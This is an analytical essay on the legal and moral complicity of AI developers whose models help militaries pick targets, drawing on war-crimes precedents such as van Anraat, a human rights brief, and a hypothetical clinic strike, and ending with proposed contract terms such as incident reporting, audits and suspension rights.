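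Critics reply that companies can easily claim influence that is hard to check. Van Ho thinks a company's leverage has to produce change, and sooner when the harm is more severe, or the company should consider ending the relationship. By this test, Anthropic's record is poor so far, because the government blacklisted the company instead of accepting its terms. OpenAI won some limits, but outsiders can't easily tell whether those limits have changed how the military chooses a target. A developer's claim of influence would be more convincing if it decided in advance what it expected to change and by when, and left if that did not happen.

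In Lepora and Goodin's framework, someone who helps make a plan can contribute more to a resulting wrong than someone who merely follows it. A developer that advises the military on how to use its model may prevent mistakes, but it also takes on more responsibility for those that remain.

### Good tools for legitimate defence

Amodei's main defence of Anthropic's military work was that democracies need to deter and resist attack. This is a strong argument for supplying some customers. If a model could help Ukraine find the launchers firing missiles at its cities, a developer that refuses to supply it is responsible for that choice too. Van Ho, who is otherwise very critical of the arms industry, agrees that states should invest in their own defence and that of their allies.

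However, a good reason to help Ukraine does not justify helping with every war the United States fights, and the Pentagon contracts are not limited to defensive wars. Van Ho says a supplier should ask who started the conflict, what the customer has done in the past fifteen years, and where the weapons might end up afterwards. These questions are sensible, though some of Van Ho's warning signs, such as significant economic inequality between groups, would apply to almost every country.

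It is also unclear how far the good a developer does can make up for the harm it contributes to. Under the Guiding Principles, a company cannot offset an abuse with good works elsewhere. Lepora and Goodin are more permissive. They think contributing to a wrong may be the right choice on balance, but that it is more honest to admit the wrong than to deny it because one meant well. So a developer could defend its decision to supply the military and still acknowledge a share of responsibility for an unlawful strike. In practice, it could press for an investigation and offer the victims' families something.

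### Who should decide how wars are fought

Vendors that comply can also use Hegseth's objection to a vendor's veto as a defence. Voters can remove a government but not a software company, so perhaps the company should supply what the law allows and leave the moral judgement to people who answer to the public. The argument is strongest when one supplier is hard to replace, as Anthropic was before the xAI deal.

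Critics distinguish between commanding an army and declining to sell to it. Smith told Microsoft's employees that the company "is not a government or a country" but, like any company, decides what to offer its customers. Israel also has an elected government, and Microsoft did not take control of its intelligence policy by closing some accounts. If a company refuses openly before the contract begins, the government can still buy elsewhere or build its own model.

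A government's approval also doesn't settle whether a use is right. Global Rights Compliance (2025) says that companies in the firearms industry "cannot, and should not, shield behind state export controls". Van Ho adds that states have a poor record of judging their own conduct. Voters are also a weak safeguard for foreigners. American voters cannot consent on behalf of the families in Minab, who could not vote in an American election.

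The democratic argument therefore supports the government's right to choose its policy and its suppliers, but it does not excuse a company that freely agrees to help. Compulsion would change this. Van Ho makes an exception for binding orders from a company's own government, and involuntary help carries no blame under Lepora and Goodin's formula. If Hegseth had carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, Anthropic would have had a far better excuse than a developer that signed because it wanted the contract.

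## Whether forbidding only the final step protects the developer

A developer that bans its model from firing weapons but lets it help choose the targets has some protection against a charge of complicity, because the ban is decent evidence that nobody at the company wanted unlawful killing. But the ban doesn't cover help the company gives before the shot, and courts have convicted suppliers who helped much earlier.

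### The case for protection

The best argument for the developer begins with the officer who approves the strike. If a shop sells a knife and the buyer stabs someone to death, we say the buyer killed the victim, not the shop. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré explained in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person usually breaks the causal link between an earlier act and the harm. An officer who studies a proposed target and orders the strike seems to act this way. By requiring the officer's approval, the developer leaves the decision with someone who knows the law of war and can refuse.

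The officer is also a check on unlawful strikes. If officers reject unlawful targets more often than lawful ones, a model that needs their approval gives less help to unlawful strikes than one that fires by itself. The government blacklisted Anthropic for keeping its ban, so the precaution is hard to dismiss as an empty gesture.

Finally, the earlier steps have many lawful uses. A translated phone call may reveal an ambush, or save families by revealing that a building is full of them. A ban on everything that could contribute to a strike would have to cover weather forecasts and fuel orders. The final step is different because a model that takes it is always using force.

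### Why accomplices usually help early

The argument about the officer shows only that the developer is not the killer. The American law professor Sanford Kadish argued in 1985 that this is why the law needs a doctrine of complicity. If the principal's free choice means that no one before him caused the crime, his helpers would go unpunished unless another rule covered them. Someone who draws a floor plan of a bank for robbers is an accomplice even if he refused to carry a gun, and even though the robbers freely chose to rob it.

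Hart and Honoré's principle also requires the officer's decision to be informed. If the officer knew that the building was a school, he is the principal, and the developer may be his accomplice. If the model's output labeled it a barracks and he could not have known otherwise, his decision was not informed, so it does not break the causal link between the developer and the deaths. The complaint would then be about a dangerous product, not complicity, and the American rule against such claims arising from combat would protect the developer with or without a red line.

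### The man who sold Iraq thiodiglycol

Frans van Anraat was a Dutch businessman who sold Iraq thiodiglycol, a chemical with civilian uses that is also the second-to-last ingredient in making mustard gas. Between April 1984 and August 1988 he bought more than 1,100 tons of it in the United States and Japan and resold it through companies in several countries, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010). Disarmament Insight's *War crimes* (2009) notes that the Netherlands did not require a special export licence for the chemical until early 1985.

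Iraq's other suppliers had stopped by the end of 1984, and from 1985 Iraq depended entirely on van Anraat. It used mustard gas in its war with Iran and against Kurds in northern Iraq. An attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988 killed thousands of civilians.

In December 2005 a court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. The presiding judge said van Anraat could not argue "that this would have happened even without his contribution", according to Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq*. An appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years in 2007. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2009 but cut the sentence by six months because the case had lasted so long.

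The appeal judges inferred what van Anraat knew from the quantity of thiodiglycol, which they held was too large to have had a civilian purpose. Iraq was at war, and he knew that it had already used the gas, according to the summary in the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. The judges assumed that he acted purely for money, but that was no defence in Dutch law, which punishes those who deliberately provide the means for a crime. He might have escaped conviction under the strictest reading of "purpose" in the Rome Statute.

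Both courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide, but for different reasons, as *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal* notes. The trial judges found that Iraq had committed genocide against the Kurds but that nobody had proved van Anraat knew of the plan. The appeal judges found insufficient evidence of genocide. Kevin Jon Heller called their conclusion "indefensible" in Opinio Juris' *Dutch Court Concludes Anfal Campaign Wasn’t Genocide* (2007), though he agreed with the acquittal. An accomplice must know about the specific crime, and a supplier can know that a customer gasses villages without knowing that it intends to destroy a people.

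After van Anraat's deliveries, chemists made the gas, workers filled the bombs, commanders chose the villages and pilots flew to them. None of their decisions cleared him of complicity in the deaths. A contract clause requiring an officer to approve each gas attack would not have cleared him either.

The judges were less clear about how closely his chemical had to be tied to a particular attack. Sluiter and Yau (2019), in *Aiding and abetting and causation in the commission of international crimes*, show that the trial court wanted proof that the chemical had gone into the gas used in the attacks listed in the indictment. The prosecution had this proof, partly from an expert who had worked on UN disarmament in Iraq. The appeal court thought it very likely that his chemical had ended up in those weapons, but it relied more on how essential his deliveries were to the whole programme.

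Prosecutors later asked for about €1.09 million of van Anraat's profits, but under the law that applied to the 1980s, The Hague District Court (2010) could take only the profit on chemicals used in the nine proven attacks. The judges estimated this profit by counting aircraft from witness statements and assuming two gas bombs for each, which came to 16 bombs at Halabja. Although Iraq could hardly have kept its programme going without him, the judges could trace only a tiny share of his profits to the nine attacks, and they ordered him to pay €3,493.

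### How a model differs from a precursor

Van Anraat's case counts strongly against the claim that early help is too remote to matter, but it is a much weaker guide to what a developer knows. A thousand tons of thiodiglycol in a country at war had one plausible use, making mustard gas, and dropping mustard gas on a town is always a crime. Even a million targeting queries, however, may all concern lawful targets, because bombing a building in a town may be legal.

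Another Dutch case is closer to AI in this respect. Guus Kouwenhoven ran logging companies in Liberia and supplied President Charles Taylor's forces with weapons, staff and transport. In 2017 an appeal court sentenced him to 19 years for aiding and abetting war crimes, and the Supreme Court confirmed the sentence in 2018. The appeal court reasoned that Kouwenhoven knew how violent the regime was and had accepted the risk that it would use the weapons for crimes. Soldiers can also use rifles lawfully, but the court did not ask what proportion of Taylor's operations were criminal, or how many of his weapons came from Kouwenhoven.

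Sluiter and Yau criticise the court for treating help with a war as help with war crimes. But they accept that it may be impossible to trace one dealer's rifle to one murder. For such cases, they propose that judges consider whether the help could have made a difference, how likely it was to serve only lawful ends, whether it went directly to the principal, and how important it was compared with help from others.

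These factors give a mixed result for Anthropic in the Iran war. Its help could have made a difference, but that help reached officers through Palantir's software, and most of the work was presumably lawful. The last point should matter most, unless the developer knows that its customer is like Taylor.

The difference between a hosted model and a chemical also counts against the developer, because it keeps providing help each day and can stop when it learns of misuse.

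### The human rights groups' brief

The Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026) argues that complying with Anthropic's red lines is "of no moment" to whether a strike is legal, and that permissive usage policies "could be evidence of Anthropic's complicity in war crimes". Five organisations filed the brief in Anthropic's San Francisco lawsuit in June 2026, as outsiders to the case supporting neither side. Four of them had filed an earlier version in March, when the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026) described the human decisions as little more than rubber stamps.

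The groups are right that the red lines don't determine whether a strike is legal, since a school has the same legal protection whoever approves the strike. They are also partly right about permissive policies, which help show that a developer knew about the targeting work, but not that it knew of a crime.

The law requires officers to assess each target, and the groups' central argument is that doing this properly would use up most of the time that AI saves. They conclude that the military can keep the speed only by breaking the law. This doesn't follow. If a model reads 10,000 messages overnight, an officer can spend the morning on the three buildings mentioned in them, and the whole process is still faster than before. Officers may not actually use the time this way, but the brief's evidence comes mainly from press reports about the pace in Iran and from Israeli soldiers in Gaza, and it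 does not establish how long American officers spent on each target.

The groups are also too quick to infer a crime from a violation. They write that every rubber-stamped recommendation violates international humanitarian law. Perhaps it does if the officer skipped a check he could have made, but that breach by the state doesn't necessarily make the officer guilty of a crime.

The brief's argument about what Anthropic knew of its customer is stronger. On 5 April, President Trump promised to destroy every power plant and bridge in Iran, and two days later he threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight". The groups argue that supplying a military under those circumstances would enable crimes, especially because Anthropic had instructed its government models to assume that users were acting under lawful authority. A public threat by the commander-in-chief is more specific than general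 criticism of AI in war. If the military had carried out the threat using target lists from Claude, and Anthropic had kept helping, the company would have been in serious difficulty. But a threat is not an order, and a ceasefire followed within days.

Judge Lin's ruling in August left the question of complicity open.

### Whether the red lines set too low a bar

Shoker and Dorsey argue on less legal grounds that the companies' red lines set "a remarkably low bar", because the red lines concern extreme cases and draw attention away from the targeting tools the companies already supply. A company can improve its reputation by looking responsible while its model does the important work in targeting.

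The argument is right about how much help the bans remove, but its claim about attention is harder to assess. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may have distracted people from Maven, but it also gave reporters a reason to write about Maven, and much of what the public knows about Claude's role came from that reporting. Even if a red line gives a developer a good reputation, that reputation doesn't contribute to a strike, so the argument shows at most that the red line deserves less credit than it gets.

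Shoker and Dorsey would rather require proof before deployment that a system can operate within the law, using tests that include the officers, followed by independent audits. Their proposal is mainly for states, which have the legal duty, and they expect companies to supply the information. It would do more for civilians than a complicity trial years later. It would also change what a developer could claim about its state of mind. A developer that had seen the model and its users fail such a test could hardly say it had trusted the officers to catch mistakes.

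### When human approval is nominal

Rosa Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law at Aberdeen, argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that an officer who approves a machine's recommendation may add only a "nominal input" to the decision. Villar distinguishes software that displays information from software that generates target profiles. An officer who sees intercepts and images on a map can work out what they mean, but one who sees only a finished profile lacks context, such as whether a man seen carrying ammunition is a fighter or a villager someone forced to help.

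The distinction is useful, and a contract could adopt it. But Villar overstates it by claiming that profiles prevent officers from making a proper assessment. An officer can open the images behind a profile if the software links to them and there is time. People often don't check, and the human rights groups cite a study in which 39 of 40 participants followed faulty automated advice they could have checked. The study gives us reason to expect weak review, but it doesn't prove that review is impossible.

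Suppose Villar is right about a particular unit, and its officers approve whatever appears on the screen. The developer can then no longer argue that an informed human choice came between its model and the deaths. But an officer who never considered what the building was may also lack the intent that a war crime requires. So the less the officers check, the weaker the case for complicity becomes, and the stronger the case that the developer and the military together built something dangerous. Critics who call the officer a rubber stamp and the developer an accomplice have to identify who committed the crime. The best candidate is a commander who knew that nobody was checking, if recklessness is enough for the crime.

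### The rules on biological and chemical weapons

The same companies forbid help with much earlier steps when the weapons are biological or chemical. By 2025 Anthropic's usage policy forbade help with the precursors of such weapons and with evading controls on buying those precursors. In May 2025 it began running filters on its most capable model to block this kind of help. OpenAI said in June 2025 that its models should avoid giving actionable steps even on topics with lawful uses, such as virology experiments. Even xAI's short policy covers these weapons. None of these companies would accept a rule that let its model design a nerve agent as long as a human decided to release it.

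The law gives a good reason to treat the two fields differently. An army may lawfully own missiles and fire them at other soldiers, but treaties of 1972 and 1993 ban biological and chemical weapons outright. The chemical treaty also forbids helping anyone "in any way" to do what it prohibits, and it now covers thiodiglycol. American law makes it a crime to knowingly assist a foreign state or an organisation in developing a biological weapon, even if nobody uses it. A developer would have to ask whether each missile strike was lawful, but it doesn't have to ask this about bioweapons because all of them are banned.

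But this explains only why a developer bans the weapon, not why the ban also covers much earlier steps, since most of those are lawful in biology too. People who study how viruses spread are usually trying to stop them. The companies restrict some of this work anyway, because one mistake could kill a great many people, and they accept that they will refuse some honest scientists. So they don't believe that a rule must permit a step just because it has lawful uses.

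Wider rules on targeting are therefore possible. Anthropic's public policy already contains one, though the company waives part of it by contract. Enforcement would be harder than in biology, however, because the danger in a target list depends on what is inside the buildings listed, and because the user being refused is more likely to be the government.

Lawmakers have followed the companies' priorities. Shoker and Dorsey observe that bills such as Illinois' SB315 require companies to assess catastrophic risks, but that such frameworks have tended to cover biological, chemical and cyber threats and leave out targeting support. A developer can therefore meet its legal duties to test its model without testing it for its wartime uses.

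### One strike in five steps

A hypothetical case shows what a final-step ban changes. An army is fighting insurgents, mostly lawfully. It uses a model that an American developer has adapted for military intelligence. The developer's contract forbids the model to approve or carry out a strike. One of the army's colonels commits a war crime by deliberately bombing clinics because they treat wounded insurgents. The manager of the developer's contract knows that the colonel's unit uses the model to find targets, but knows nothing about the clinics.

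The model translates thousands of intercepted calls, and in one of them a woman mentions that the wounded are in a house on Mill Street. It then matches phones to places and finds that insurgents' phones often stop at the house, which it puts third on a list of proposed targets. It drafts the strike file, with a recommended weapon, an estimate that 40 people are inside and a note that the house is probably a clinic. The colonel reads the file and orders the strike.

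The next table shows the developer's legal position before anyone has warned it. The three middle columns show whether the help would be enough under each standard. The tribunals required the help to have a substantial effect, the Rome Statute may require less, and under American criminal law help with any part of the crime is generally enough.

| Step | Contribution: international tribunals | Contribution: Rome Statute | Contribution: US criminal law | Manager's knowledge and purpose |
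|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating calls | Doubtful | Possibly enough | Probably enough | Neither |
| Linking phones to places | Arguable | Probably enough | Probably enough | Neither |
| Nominating the house | Enough | Enough | Enough | Neither |
| Drafting the strike file | Enough | Enough | Enough | Neither |
| Approving the strike | None by the model | None by the model | None by the model | Neither |

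The manager is not guilty at any step under any of the standards. The model's output contains the word "clinic", but nobody at the developer has read it, and only a person's knowledge counts under the law. Her ignorance protects her, and it would protect her equally if the contract had no red line and the colonel had preferred to approve his own strikes.

Now suppose that UN investigators send the developer a report. It names the colonel's unit, documents four bombed clinics and quotes messages in which he and two of his staff planned the attacks. The manager reads it, believes it and keeps the service running for the unit. Two months later the colonel bombs a fifth clinic, using the model for the same work as before.

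| Step | International tribunals (knowledge required) | Rome Statute (purpose, or knowledge of a group's plan) | US criminal law (intent required) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating calls | Knowledge, but doubtful contribution: probably not guilty | Knowledge without purpose: guilty only if this counts as a contribution to the group's crime | Knowledge without clear intent: probably not guilty |
| Linking phones to places | Knowledge and arguable contribution: could go either way | Knowledge without purpose: possibly guilty under the group provision | Knowledge without clear intent: probably not guilty |
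| Nominating the clinic | Knowledge and contribution: probably guilty | Knowledge without clear purpose: probably guilty under the group provision | Knowledge: guilty if a jury infers intent |
| Drafting the strike file | Knowledge and contribution: probably guilty | Knowledge without clear purpose: probably guilty under the group provision | Knowledge: guilty if a jury infers intent |
| Approving the strike | No contribution by the model | No contribution by the model | No contribution by the model |

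The report changes the result far more than the red line does. It gives the manager knowledge at every step, so the remaining disputes are how much the help mattered and whether she wanted it to succeed. A jury would be more likely to infer that she wanted this if her engineers had tuned the rankings for this unit after she read the report. If the colonel had acted alone, the group provision of the Rome Statute would not apply, and the prosecutor would have to prove purpose. Under the standard the Dutch court applied to Kouwenhoven, prosecutors might not need the report if the army was already notorious.

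In both tables, the red line affects only the last row. After the report, the red line is also weak evidence about the manager's purpose, because it does not stop a human from bombing clinics.

### Terms that would change the result

A limit on target nomination would do the most to reduce the developer's contribution. The contract could follow Villar's distinction and let the model translate, search and display, but not propose or rank targets. In the invented case, this would remove the nomination and the strike file, the two steps where conviction is most likely. But it would also remove much of the speed the military is paying for, and it would be easy to get around. An analyst could ask for all buildings that insurgents' phones have visited, sorted by number of visits, and use the result as a target list.

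Incident reporting would require the customer to tell the developer when civilians have died in a strike whose file included the model's work. The manager would then have heard about the first clinic, not the fourth, and Amodei could have answered the question about Minab instead of saying he did not know. Reporting would take little extra staff time, since the military is supposed to investigate such deaths anyway. The political difficulty would be greater, because a government that withholds its findings from the public may not want a supplier to have them. The developer would also gain knowledge that a prosecutor could use against it.

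Audit rights would let reviewers with security clearances examine a sample of strike files. Such reviewers could have found the note about the clinic without waiting for the UN. Audits are expensive, and the reviewers may not be allowed to tell the company's executives what they read. They could instead report only whether the developer should continue, limit or stop the service to a particular unit. Executives who ignored that recommendation could not claim ignorance just because the details were secret.

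A right to suspend the service lets the developer act on what it learns. Commanders fairly object that a model might stop in the middle of an operation, and judges in Anthropic's Washington case took that objection seriously. A narrower right would meet most of the objection. The developer could switch off target nomination for one unit, after a few days' notice, and leave translation running for everyone, much as Microsoft cut off only some of its services to Israel.

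Asking for any of these terms is risky. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic over two narrow exceptions, and a developer that wanted all four terms might lose the contract. If it can get only some of them, it should secure the right to suspend before reports and audits. Without that right, reports and audits would leave the manager knowing about the clinics and bound by contract to keep helping, and the contract would be no defence to complicity in a war crime.
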